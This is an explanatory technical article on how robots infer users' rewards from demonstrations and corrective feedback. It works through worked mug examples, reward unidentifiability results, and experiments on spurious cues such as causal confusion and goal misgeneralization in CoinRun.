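# Learning rewards that ignore irrelevant visual concepts from demonstrations and corrective feedback

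## The user's aim and the cues a robot can mistake for it

In reward learning, a robot infers what a person wants from their behaviour, instead of following an objective that an engineer wrote beforehand. The person may demonstrate the task, push the robot's arm aside, or say what went wrong. This evidence always includes details the person didn't mean to convey. A video of someone fetching a mug also shows the mug's colour, the table and a nearby bowl, and the robot can learn to base its behaviour on any of these.

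In a household example from *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023), someone buys a factory-trained robot, tells it "get my mug", and watches it crash. The robot saw ceramic and metal mugs in the factory, but this mug is glass. Two owners could give the same order in the same kitchen and want different things. One would want the robot to pick up the glass mug as it does the others. The other considers the glass object a cup, so the material matters and the robot should leave it where it is.

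A reward function scores states or trajectories by how well they serve the user's aim. A trajectory is a sequence of states, with or without the robot's actions. A policy, usually a neural network, maps what the robot observes to an action. A demonstration is a trajectory the user provides to show the desired behaviour. A visual concept is a property of a scene that a person can name, such as an object's colour, material, shape or presence. A concept is task-relevant if changing it should change the behaviour this user wants, and task-irrelevant otherwise. Material is therefore irrelevant for the first owner and relevant for the second, and a designer who has met neither cannot know which applies.

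*It's Not Just More Demos* (2026) turns the idea into a test that compares two images of one situation. The images differ only in, for example, lighting or a distractor (an object in the scene that is not part of the task). If the expert would act identically in both, so that a\*(first image) = a\*(second image), the change preserves the task. A large difference between the policy's actions on the two images then shows that the policy is sensitive to something that should not matter. For the glass mug, the equation holds if one owner is the expert but not if the other is.

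For the first owner, "ceramic or metal" is a spurious cue, a task-irrelevant concept that predicts the right behaviour in the training data and that a learner may therefore use. The cue does no harm in the factory, but it does after a distribution shift, when the situations met in use differ from those met in training. In an example from *TransMASK* (2026), the person demonstrating attends only to a block, its target and the robot, but the camera also records the table's texture, so the policy may fail at the same task on a marble table. Peng and colleagues distinguish a shift in the state (the mug is now glass) from a shift in the reward (the factory trained the robot to fetch apples, and the user wants any fruit). The glass mug is a state shift for both owners, and also a reward shift for whichever owner disagrees with the factory about what a mug is. *What Matters, When?* (2026) considers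 the problem unresolved even for vision-language-action models (VLAs), large policies that take images and an instruction and output robot actions.

### From demonstrations to a reward

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) divides imitation learning (learning a task from demonstrations) into two main approaches. Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning to train a network until its actions come close to the demonstrator's. Small errors then carry the robot into states the demonstrator never visited, where it makes larger ones. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) first infers a reward function from the demonstrations, then looks for a policy that scores well on it. In the textbook's example, a robot learns to cross a city from a driver's routes. Behaviour cloning may teach the robot to turn right at one particular junction, while IRL may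 recover the driver's preference for fast roads with few stop signs, which still applies on streets the driver never used.

The simplest reward is a weighted sum of features, which are numbers computed from a state or trajectory. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) write it as R(ξ) = ω · Φ(ξ), where ξ is a trajectory, Φ its feature totals and ω the user's weights. For the mug, the features might be the length of the trip, the closest approach to a laptop, and a number that is 1 if the object in the gripper is glass and 0 otherwise. The first owner gives that last feature a weight of zero, while the second gives it a weight well below zero.

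People demonstrate imperfectly, so the learner needs a link between reward and behaviour that tolerates mistakes. The usual choice is the noisily rational model, also called Boltzmann-rational:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(β R(ξ))

The coefficient β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. The choice is random at β = 0, and the probability concentrates on the best trajectory as β grows. The exponential form is convenient, but it also has some theoretical justification. Gammelli and colleagues derive it, for deterministic environments, as the maximum-entropy distribution over trajectories whose average features match the expert's. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive it by assuming that the person's choices are, on average, close to the best option.

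Suppose that only two trajectories are possible. In A the robot brings the glass vessel from the near shelf, and in B it brings a ceramic mug from the far one. Let the first owner's reward be 2 for A and 1 for B, because the trip is shorter, and the second owner's be −1 for A and 1 for B. With β = 1, the chance that each owner would demonstrate A is:

First owner: exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)) ≈ 0.73

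Second owner: exp(−1) / (exp(−1) + exp(1)) ≈ 0.12

Suppose someone demonstrates A, and the robot does not know which owner it has. If it started at even odds, Bayes' rule gives the first owner's reward a probability of 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.12), or about 0.86. With β = 3 the same demonstration would raise that probability above 0.99, and with β = 0 it would leave it at 0.5. The probability would also stay at 0.5 after a demonstration in a kitchen where every mug is ceramic and the two rewards agree about each possible trip, which is why demonstrations are ambiguous.

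A real demonstration is a choice among all the trajectories the person could have shown, and the sum in the denominator runs over that whole set. No one shows the person this set. Jeon and colleagues point out that the learner has to assume what the options were, and that a wrong assumption can produce a wrong reward.

### Three faults that look the same

An owner who finds the glass mug still on the shelf can see that the robot failed, but often not why. Peng and colleagues observe that even a crash into the coffee table does not identify the mug's material as the cause. The table or the mug's position is just as plausible a cause.

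If the reward is wrong, the robot smoothly performs the wrong task, such as fetching the ceramic mug for an owner who wanted the glass one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a well-known example of an agent trained by trial and error to collect a coin. In new conditions, the agent could still get through levels but no longer pursued the coin.

A robot can also fail because its policy misreads the scene, even when its reward is right, and teaching it more about the user's preferences would not fix that. Depth cameras, for example, measure glass poorly. In *Masked Depth Modeling for Spatial Perception* (2026), a robotic hand grasped a transparent cup in 12 of 20 trials using raw depth readings, and in 16 of 20 using readings that a trained model had repaired. With so few trials, that gap could be luck. The difference was larger for a transparent storage box,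 which the hand could not grasp at all using the raw readings but grasped in 10 of 20 trials using the repaired ones.

The remaining possibility is that the robot lacks skill. It has the right aim and an accurate picture of the scene but still drops the mug. This is common in large policies. *From Intention to Execution* (2025) found that most VLAs built on pretrained vision-language models had the right intention in 80 to 100% of cases but finished the task far less often.

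Mixing these up can lead people to fix the wrong component. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares a robot that grasps a cloth and drops it with a simulated version of the run in which the robot reaches for the basket instead. Both runs count as failures, but the first is a problem of execution and the second of target choice, so anyone relying on the simulation would work on target choice when the robot needs better execution.

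How well the cause of a failure can be identified depends on the available evidence. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) injected known faults into a simulated arm and trained classifiers to name them. When an object slipped out of the gripper, a classifier using force data identified the cause with 0.99 accuracy, while no classifier using camera images got above 0.55. When the robot could not find its target, a classifier using images reached 0.91. Pathak and Krishna note that part of this difference follows from the design, since friction and grip force never appear in a rendered image. The result still suggests that a user who only watches the robot may be unable to tell why it dropped an object, though they did not test human observers.

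In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 326 participants watched videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a disposable water bottle in the bin. In one video it binned a reusable thermos instead, and 42% of the people who saw that video called it a success. Across all the videos, 95 participants gave answers about physical difficulty that did not match what the experimenters had staged, mostly because they mistook a freeze or a wrong choice of object for a fumble. The participants were watching someone else's robot online, and owners might pay closer attention when their own belongings are involved. But a method that relies on users to report what went wrong has to allow for errors of this size.

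The three faults are also hard to tell apart by inspecting a policy that maps images straight to actions. No part of the network is labelled "reward" or "scene", so any of the three could have caused the crash over the glass mug.

### Fitting a reward, or making a policy ignore a concept

Some methods for dealing with irrelevant concepts fit an explicit reward. Bıyık and colleagues estimate the weights ω. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) fits a reward to people's demonstrations with maximum-entropy IRL, which uses the exponential model above. If the features have names, an engineer can check the weight on "glass", and a different robot can in principle optimise the same reward in a different kitchen.

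Other methods don't use an explicit reward. Peng and colleagues learn from the user which concept is irrelevant, then fine-tune the policy (train it a little further) so that the concept stops affecting its actions. *TransMASK* also aims for a policy that filters task-irrelevant information out of its input.

Peng and colleagues nonetheless call their goal the "user desired reward", which is defensible. Suppose the user values a trip equally whether the mug is ceramic or glass, and the two mugs handle alike. The best action is then the same in both scenes. Unless several actions tie for best, a policy that acts differently in the two scenes must be wrong in at least one, and making it insensitive to material removes that error. It doesn't remove other errors, since a robot that never moves is also insensitive to material. The user's demonstration has to supply the rest of the aim, and Peng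 and colleagues evaluate the fine-tuned policy on new tasks drawn from the user's reward.

Designers usually produce this insensitivity with data augmentation, which adds altered copies of training examples. Here, the copies change the scene but keep the actions. From one recording of an arm lifting a glass mug, the designer makes copies where the mug is ceramic, metal, or blue, and pairs each with the original motion. Because the correct action stays the same as the mug's material and color vary, those features no longer help the network predict the action.

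*ReShoot* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) does this with real recordings. It extracts the outlines from each video frame and uses a video generator to redraw the scene inside them with a new colour, material or background. On two physical robots, policies trained on the recordings alone never succeeded with recoloured objects. Adding the redrawn copies raised success to 42.9% on one robot and 47.5% on the other. The copies work only as a supplement. On LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, policies scored 96.9% when trained on recordings alone, 96.5% on an even mixture, and 77.0% on redrawn data alone.

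Augmentation can go wrong because it keeps the original actions. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes ROSIE, a system that repainted a drawer as a sink in 779 recordings of a robot putting down a can. This raised success at a real sink from 0% to 60%. The survey adds that the original actions remain valid only if the new geometry supports the same motion. For example, if the edit removes a mug's handle, a grasp that relied on the handle would close on empty space.

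Neither *ReShoot* nor *Augmentron* asks the user which properties are irrelevant. In *ReShoot*, a language model picks the attribute to vary. *Augmentron* (Tandon, Doriwala and Choghari, 2026) varies the surroundings and the work surface but not the task objects. Kim and colleagues do rewrite the instruction to match each edit, so that "black bowl" becomes "red metal bowl", which partly protects properties the user mentions. But "Get my mug" doesn't mention a material, so redrawing glass mugs as ceramic ones helps the first owner but trains the second owner's robot to fetch the wrong object.

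Only the owner can settle the matter, through corrective feedback, which is anything a user provides to correct learned behaviour. The most familiar kind is a new demonstration in the situation where the robot failed. A user can also push the arm onto a better path. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) score such a push with the two-trajectory formula above, using the corrected path as A and the robot's original path as B. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) have the robot replay the same motion while the user moves or changes objects in the scene until the motion is acceptable. A sentence such as "do not go over the water" works as feedback once the learner has matched it to the trajectories that comply. The user can also mark the parts of a scene that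 matter. Sometimes the robot begins the exchange, as in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, where it names the feature it is uncertain about and requests demonstrations. Finally, the user can judge a concept directly. In the method of Peng and colleagues, the user watches what the robot would have done with a ceramic mug and then says whether the material should matter.

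## Mathematical analysis of what demonstrations leave undecided

Suppose a user owns a red mug and a blue mug. In all her demonstrations, the red mug is on the right and she reaches for it. She may want the red mug, or she may equally want whichever mug is on the right, perhaps because she keeps the left side of the shelf for guests.

A reward for this task needs two features. "Red" is 1 if the robot takes the red mug and 0 otherwise, and "right" is 1 if it takes the mug on the right. Call their weights w₁ and w₂. In the demonstrated scene the red mug earns w₁ + w₂ and the blue mug earns 0, so the noisily rational model with β = 1 gives:

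P(red mug) = exp(w₁ + w₂) / (exp(w₁ + w₂) + 1)

The weights enter only through their sum. If the mugs swap sides, the red mug earns w₁ and the blue one earns w₂, and the probability depends on the difference w₁ − w₂ instead. Three pairs of weights with the same sum then come apart:

| Weights (red, right) | P(red mug), red on the right | P(red mug), red on the left |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
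| (0, 2) | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| (1, 1) | 0.88 | 0.50 |

More demonstrations of the same kind do not help distinguish the three pairs. Each demonstration multiplies the likelihood of every pair by the same 0.88, so a robot that began with even odds between them still has even odds after a thousand. The extra demonstrations only improve the estimate of the sum. If the user never takes the blue mug, that estimate keeps rising, because a sum of 2 gives ten such choices in a row a probability of 0.28, while a sum of 4 gives them 0.83. An engineer therefore has to cap the weights or penalise large ones.

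The squared penalty then determines a preference that the user never expressed. Among pairs that add up to 2, the sum of squares is smallest for (1, 1), where it is 2, compared with 4 for (2, 0) and (0, 2). Maximum-margin planning, one of the standard IRL methods that Gammelli and colleagues describe, would also split the weight equally here, because it minimises squared weights while requiring the expert's behaviour to score higher than the alternatives by a margin. If the mugs were swapped, the robot would be indifferent between them, which suits neither a user who wants red nor one who wants the right-hand mug. A penalty on absolute values is 2 for all three pairs, so it selects none of them. Maximum-entropy IRL matches the average value of each feature, but "red" and "right" are always equal in these demonstrations, so matching one matches the other.

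A single answer from the user helps much more. If she says the side does not matter, then w₂ is 0, and since the weights sum to 2, they must be (2, 0).

She could also demonstrate once with the mugs swapped. If she never makes mistakes and reaches for the red mug, that one choice rules out (0, 2). If she is noisily rational, the choice is strong evidence against (0, 2) but doesn't rule it out. Starting from equal odds on the three pairs, the robot would assign probabilities of 0.59 to (2, 0), 0.33 to (1, 1) and 0.08 to (0, 2). Three such choices in a row would raise the probability of (2, 0) to 0.84. With enough demonstrations, the swapped scene fixes w₁ − w₂ at 2 and the original scene fixes w₁ + w₂ at 2, so only (2, 0) fits both.

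Changing the type of feedback without changing the scene does not help the learner separate w₁ from w₂. Suppose the robot heads for the blue mug in the original layout and the user pushes its arm towards the red one. The learner compares a reward of 0 with a reward of w₁ + w₂, so the correction gives information only about the same sum as before.

### The set of rewards that fit a behaviour

The red mug is a small case of a problem that Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called degeneracy: a large set of rewards makes the observed policy optimal. They worked out exactly which rewards belong to the set. Let R list the reward of every state, let P_π hold the probabilities of moving between states under the observed policy π, and let P_a hold the same probabilities when the agent takes action a. Let γ, a number between 0 and 1, discount later rewards.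 Then π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹ R is the long-run value of each state if the agent follows π. The inequality means that taking action a once and then returning to π never gives a higher value than following π throughout. Each condition is linear in R, so the rewards that satisfy them all form a region with flat sides. For the mugs, the only condition is w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0. The weights (−1, 3) satisfy it, although they describe someone who dislikes red.

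A reward of zero everywhere is also always consistent with the demonstrations, because every policy is optimal under it. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that no method can avoid this ambiguity. A completely indifferent user might take the red mug every time out of habit, while another user does the same because she likes red. An algorithm guaranteed to recognise the first user as indifferent would misjudge the second.

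Ng and Russell's remedy was to pick the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the most. Amin and Singh describe the usual version, which adds a penalty on the absolute size of the rewards. Applied to the mug weights, this rule gives all three pairs in the table the same score, because under each pair the chosen mug beats the other by 2 and the absolute weights add up to 2.

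A demonstrator who makes mistakes can reveal more than a perfect one. A perfect demonstrator shows only that w₁ + w₂ is not negative, whereas a noisily rational one takes the blue mug 12% of the time, and that rate reveals that the sum is 2. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) finds the same pattern for comparisons between trajectories: noiseless judgements give only the order, while noisy ones also carry information about how much better one option is. According to the paper, this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. Real users' mistakes may not follow an exponential rule, in which case the learner could misjudge the strength of their preferences. Even with the right noise model, the extra information concerns only the sum, so it does not determine how much of the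 sum comes from colour and how much from side.

### Harmless ambiguity and ambiguity that changes behaviour

Much of this ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh prove that multiplying every state's reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to every state's reward, leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged in every possible environment. They compare the multiplication to counting in cents instead of dollars. They call this kind of ambiguity "representational", and they use "experimental" for ambiguity that a well-chosen new environment could remove.

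Reward shaping is a less obvious harmless change. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that an engineer can add a bonus to each move from state s to state s′ without changing the optimal policy, provided the bonus has the form

γh(s′) − h(s)

where h assigns any number to each state. Suppose h is 5 beside the shelf and 0 both at the start and once the task is over, with γ = 0.9. Arriving at the shelf adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Finishing the task from there adds −5, which the discount for the later step reduces to −4.5, so the bonuses cancel. The same happens along any route: each intermediate h appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and only the value at the start remains, which all routes share. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from positive scaling, no other change is safe in general. A bonus that isn't a difference of this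 kind can lead an agent to a worse policy.

Moving weight from "red" to "right" leaves behaviour unchanged on the original shelf only because the two features always occur together there. The change is neither a scaling nor a shaping of the reward.

Skalse and colleagues give a test that covers both situations. Let f(R) be the data that a reward R would produce, and g(R) the result that the engineer needs, such as the robot's behaviour in use. If R\* is the true reward, the ambiguity is harmless when, for every other reward R′,

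f(R′) = f(R\*) implies g(R′) = g(R\*)

In the mug example, f is the probability of taking the red mug when it is on the right. If the robot will only work with that arrangement, g is the same probability and the condition holds. If someone may swap the mugs, g includes the swapped scene and the condition fails.

The guarantee for apprenticeship learning that Gammelli and colleagues explain is similarly limited. If a robot's average feature totals are within ε of the expert's, its expected reward is also within ε of the expert's, for any true weights of length at most 1. The robot can therefore perform well without finding the true weights. A robot that takes the red mug 88% of the time on the original shelf matches the user on both features there. On the swapped shelf, it cannot match 88% on both, because taking the red mug now means leaving the one on the right.

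Skalse and colleagues also list exactly what an unlimited supply of noisily rational demonstrations leaves undetermined. The list includes shaping and the reward for any transition that the demonstrator could never reach. The second item explains the mug example. The weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) give the same rewards for everything that can happen on the original shelf, 2 for the red mug and 0 for the blue, and differ only on a shelf that never occurs in training.

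The same analysis suggests a way to fill the gap without physically rearranging the mugs. When the user compares only whole trajectories that start from the usual scenes, the rewards of transitions unreachable from those scenes remain undetermined. If she can also compare short fragments that start in any scene, including ones absent from training, this ambiguity remains only for physically impossible transitions. Comparing two clips of a shelf with the mugs swapped, one ending with the red mug in the gripper and the other with the blue, would therefore give direct evidence of whether she cares about colour or side.

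Third, demonstrations leave undecided how the reward varies with an action's outcome when that outcome depends on chance. Suppose the gripper lifts a mug cleanly half the time and lets it slip half the time. A reward of 1 for either outcome has an average of 1, and so does a reward of 3 for a clean lift and −1 for a slip, so demonstrations in that kitchen cannot distinguish the two rewards. If the mug slips nine times in ten in the next kitchen, the averages become 1 and −0.6. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the chances of the outcomes differ between training and use, the learned reward for an action can have any average in use and still fit the training data. This ambiguity disappears if the reward depends only on the state and the action.

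### What a second environment adds

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, measured how much remains open even when the learner has seen every state. They assume a demonstrator who follows a version of the noisily rational model for sequences of actions. The rewards f that fit the policy π are then exactly those of the form

f(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

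where T gives the probability of reaching each next state s′, the sum runs over those states, and v is any function of the state. The learner can choose v freely, much as an engineer can choose h in reward shaping. A count of unknowns gives the same answer. With 10 states and 3 actions, the reward consists of 30 numbers. The policy supplies only 20, because the three action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, and 10 numbers stay free.

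Cao and colleagues show that observing the same user in a second, sufficiently different environment determines the reward up to a constant. Observing her under a second discount factor does too, though an experimenter could hardly impose one on a person. The red mug is a small example of the same pattern, in which each arrangement of the shelf gives one equation.

Amin and Singh asked how many environments a learner would need to infer an agent's reward if it could design them freely. Their algorithm first finds the best and worst states by pairing states and letting the agent stay in one or move to the other, which halves the candidates each round. It then offers the agent a choice between staying in a given state and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. By adjusting the odds until the agent switches, the algorithm measures that state's reward on a scale from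 0 to 1, and it can do this for all states at once. The number of environments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, the algorithm needs about 7 rounds each for the best state, the worst state and the gambles.

No one can rearrange a real kitchen so freely, and the proof assumes an agent who always acts optimally. Amin and Singh therefore also tested a learner that could only build walls in a 10-by-10 grid. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. They also tried learning from a single environment, using many mazes and settings, and even the best of these misjudged at least one square's value by more than 5 on average. An agent that walks straight to the best square reveals little about the rewards on the others. If a wall makes that square hard to reach, the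 agent's detour shows which lesser squares also carry a reward, much as swapping the mugs shows whether the user cares about colour.

An experimenter does not have to choose the environments. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies an agent that works through a series of tasks and receives a demonstration whenever it surprises the person by acting worse than they would have. A robot's owner is in a similar position to that person. A robot with the weights (0, 2) could fetch the right mug for months, until someone puts the mugs back the other way round. The user's correction is then informative because it comes in the scene where the candidate rewards disagree, but she can give it only after the robot has fetched the wrong mug.

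### Indifference and inattention look alike

Varied scenes are not enough if the user pays uneven attention. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu replace the single β of the noisily rational model with a separate coefficient for each feature. If θᵢ is the weight the user gives to feature i, βᵢ the care she takes over it and φᵢ(τ) its total along trajectory τ, then

P(τ) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁(τ) + β₂θ₂φ₂(τ) + …)

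The exponent depends on βᵢ and θᵢ only through their product, kᵢ = βᵢθᵢ, and so does the normalizing sum over all trajectories. Two users with the same products therefore produce the same distribution of demonstrations, and neither more demonstrations nor more varied scenes can distinguish them. Because care is never negative, the sign of a nonzero product shows whether the user likes or dislikes the feature. A product near zero may mean that she is indifferent (θᵢ ≈ 0) or that she wasn't attending (βᵢ ≈ 0).

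Suppose the two mugs now appear on either side at random, the side does not matter, and the user takes the red one 55% of the time. The product of weight and care for "red" is then ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. She may have a weak preference (a weight of 0.2) and have chosen with full care (1), or she may have a strong preference (a weight of 2) but have been so busy steering the arm past a vase that her care was only 0.1.

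If a single β applied to the whole task, the ambiguity between β and the weights would be harmless, because halving β and doubling every weight preserves all the trade-offs. But when the user takes more care over some concepts than others, a learner that assumes equal care gets the trade-offs wrong. Suppose the user gives equal weight to getting the red mug and to keeping it upright, but attends to colour a tenth as much as to uprightness. The learner will conclude that uprightness matters ten times as much as colour, and will choose a mug of another colour if it can hold that one slightly more upright.

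Separating the two factors requires changing the care while keeping the weight fixed. If the robot asks each user to think about colour and her care rises to 1, the user with the strong preference will take the red mug 88% of the time, and the other will still take it 55% of the time. Merker, Walker and Bobu build their querying method on this idea. The inference still depends on an assumption about how much care the request produces, because the new demonstrations also determine only the product of care and weight.

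### Correlated inputs and the amount of data

The same difficulty arises for a policy that copies actions without an explicit reward. Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, analyse a linear policy as background to a method in which teachers mark and describe what matters. Put the robot's inputs, one row per moment, in a matrix M, and the demonstrated actions in a matrix U. Without errors by the teacher, the true weights W\* satisfy U = MW\*. If a cup always stands next to a bowl, some non-zero V satisfies MV = 0, and then

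M(W\* + V) = MW\* = U

The weights W\* + V fit the demonstrations perfectly but fail once the bowl moves, because the new inputs multiplied by V no longer give zero. The same algebra applies to the red mug. On the original shelf, the two options' features differ by (1, 1). Adding V = (−2, 2) turns the weights (2, 0) into (0, 2) and changes the reward difference by −2 + 2 = 0. After the swap, the features differ by (1, −1), and the same V changes the reward difference by −4, from 2 in favour of the red mug to 2 against it.

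Dai and colleagues state this result too broadly when they write that any non-zero correlation between inputs produces infinitely many solutions. That happens only when the inputs have an exact linear relationship or outnumber the examples. Inputs often outnumber examples when the data are images, since even a 100 by 100 pixel picture contains 30,000 colour values. If the cup and bowl are usually but not always together, ordinary least squares has a single solution, and the correlation only makes it less precise. For two inputs with correlation r, the variance of each estimated weight rises by a factor of 1/(1 − r²), which is about 5 at r = 0.9 and 50 at r = 0.99.

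More demonstrations then help because they tend to include more exceptions. If 5 of the user's 100 demonstrations had the mugs swapped and she took the red mug in 4 of those, the odds favoring (2, 0) over (0, 2) would be e⁶, or about 400 to 1. The other 95 demonstrations would not change these odds.

Their second claim concerns how much data a policy needs as its number of features d grows. Dai and colleagues set out to prove that the need grows exponentially, but their own equations don't support this. They assume independent features with variance s² and errors by the teacher with variance σ². With N examples, the variance of each estimated weight is then about σ²/(Ns²), whatever the number of features. Adding this up over d weights gives

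total squared error ≈ dσ² / (Ns²)

To keep the total below a limit E, the teacher needs N ≈ dσ²/(Es²) examples, so doubling the number of features roughly doubles the number of examples. This approximation replaces a random matrix with its average. The exact result for normally distributed features has N − d − 1 in place of N, which adds d + 1 examples and keeps the growth linear. With σ² = s² and E = 0.1, the exact result gives 111 examples for 10 features, 221 for 20 and 1,101 for 100. If each extra feature doubled the requirement, 20 features would require more than 113,000 examples.

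The mistake lies in how Dai and colleagues read their measure of uncertainty, the entropy of the estimated weights:

h = (d/2) ln(2πeσ² / (Ns²))

They observe that h rises linearly with d and falls only with the logarithm of N, and conclude that N must grow exponentially to compensate. But the factor d/2 multiplies the logarithm of N as well, so each additional example removes more entropy when there are more features. Holding h at a fixed level H and solving for N gives

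N = 2πe(σ²/s²) exp(−2H/d)

As d grows, the last factor approaches 1 and N levels off, so the claim of exponential growth fails even by the paper's own measure.

Their practical advice to use few features still holds, because even linear growth requires many demonstrations when the inputs are pixels. This growth is also a second reason to ask the user which concepts matter. If she can rule out 90 of 100 features, the requirement in the example above falls from 1,101 demonstrated moments to 111. Her answer also distinguishes a relevant feature from an irrelevant one that always accompanied it, as "right" did with "red", which no number of further demonstrations on the original shelf could do.

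## Experiments that plant a misleading cue in the training data

When a household robot fetches the wrong mug, nobody can be sure which part of the scene misled it. Researchers can remove that doubt by building the training data themselves. They choose what the right behaviour depends on, add another cue that accompanies it, and then test the learner on cases where the two no longer match. If the learner follows the cue, the failure is real and its cause is known. Such an experiment gives little evidence of how often the failure occurs in ordinary data, because the experimenter chose how closely the cue would track the right behaviour, and often chose a perfect match. The mug example showed that several rewards fit this kind of data equally well, and only an experiment can show which of them a neural network learns.

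### The brake light

The best-known example is a thought experiment in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). Two networks learn to drive by copying the same driver. One sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard covered. The first network can predict braking from the light, so it learns to brake when the light is on. When the network itself drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, so it may ignore a pedestrian. The second network drives better despite having less information, because it has to use the pedestrian to predict braking.

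De Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to what the learner saw in five simulated tasks, including three Atari games. In the games, the action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Experts often repeat an action, so the number predicted the next action well. The comparison policies had the same architecture and demonstrations, but without the number.

All the policies predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on held-out demonstrations. When they controlled the game, the policies that were shown the previous action needed many more demonstrations to play as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, they played worse even though they predicted the expert's actions in held-out demonstrations better. The number showing the previous action records the expert's choice during training but the policy's own choice in use, so a policy that relies on it repeats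 its mistakes.

The remedy starts by treating each input as either a cause of the expert's action or not. A candidate causal graph is then a list G of ones and zeros, in effect a relevance mask, and n inputs allow 2ⁿ of them. Instead of training a network for each mask, de Haan and colleagues trained one network on masks drawn at random:

action = f(X ⊙ G, G)

Here X holds the inputs, and ⊙ multiplies each input by its entry in the mask G. The network also receives G, which distinguishes hidden inputs from inputs that are zero. After training, setting G to any mask gives the policy that uses only the inputs that mask keeps.

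The demonstrations could not reveal the right mask. A standard statistical test checks whether an input still carries information about the action once the previous state and action are known. In MountainCar, one of the simulated tasks, the two real causes and the planted cue each carried between 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information about the action. Given the previous state and action, each carried less than 0.03 bits, so the test would have rejected the real causes along with the cue. The real causes, the car's position and speed, add almost no information because they follow from the previous state and action.

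The learner needs new evidence from outside the demonstrations. In one version of the method, it tries out masks, records the total reward of each run, and uses linear regression to estimate which mask entries raise the reward. This found the right mask within tens of runs in MountainCar and Hopper, a simulated hopping robot. In the other version, the learner finds the states where the masks disagree most and asks the expert what to do there. This also found the right mask in both tasks, with far fewer questions than DAgger, a method in which the expert labels the states that the learner visits. On the Atari games, trial runs worked but expert queries did not. De Haan and colleagues suspect that agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for high reward. A kitchen robot has no reward signal, so its owner would have to rate every trial run.

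The method also needs inputs that each describe one thing. For the games, a separate network compressed every frame into 30 or 50 numbers before any masking. When de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's three inputs together, the average reward after expert queries fell from −140 to −165. They tested the method only in synthetic settings, and there is still no general remedy. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), researchers have needed a separate fix for each form of the problem, such as a driving policy that keeps a stopped car stopped, and have not shown that any fix works for another form.

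### A coin that was always on the right

Agents that learn from rewards rather than by copying can also pick up such a cue. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, gives an example from CoinRun, a video game in which the character starts at the left of a level and earns a reward only by reaching the coin. The agents trained on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end. When the coin was somewhere else, they generally ran to the end anyway, even though the reward had been correct throughout training.

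An agent that runs to the right will still hit some coins by accident, so its success rate is hard to interpret without a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and found that the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. A script that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The difference of 3.6 points could come entirely from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and pits. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, an agent that could not see the coin, so their rates are not directly comparable with these.

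Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it wherever it was. But the amount of variation needed depends on the task. When the goal was cheese in the top right corner of a maze, agents kept using its location as a cue until it could appear in quite a large region.

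Armstrong and colleagues also tested an agent that asks a person which reward is correct. The agent explored 50 levels with the coin moved, without receiving any reward, and formed two hypotheses about what had earned the reward in training. It then showed a person an image typical of each, and the person chose the one for the coin. After practising on the new levels with that reward, the agent got the coin 71.70% of the time. An agent that practised without the person's answer, pursuing the average of the two hypotheses, got it 65.42% of the time. The answer therefore added about six percentage points. The rest of the gain over the standard agent came without it, but the standard agent had not practised on such levels. The algorithm is proprietary to the lead author's company, which makes the result hard for others to check.

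Another maze experiment is closer to the mug problem because both cues are visual. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. As with the red mug on the right, the training data fitted either choice, but the agent usually chose by colour without being instructed to.

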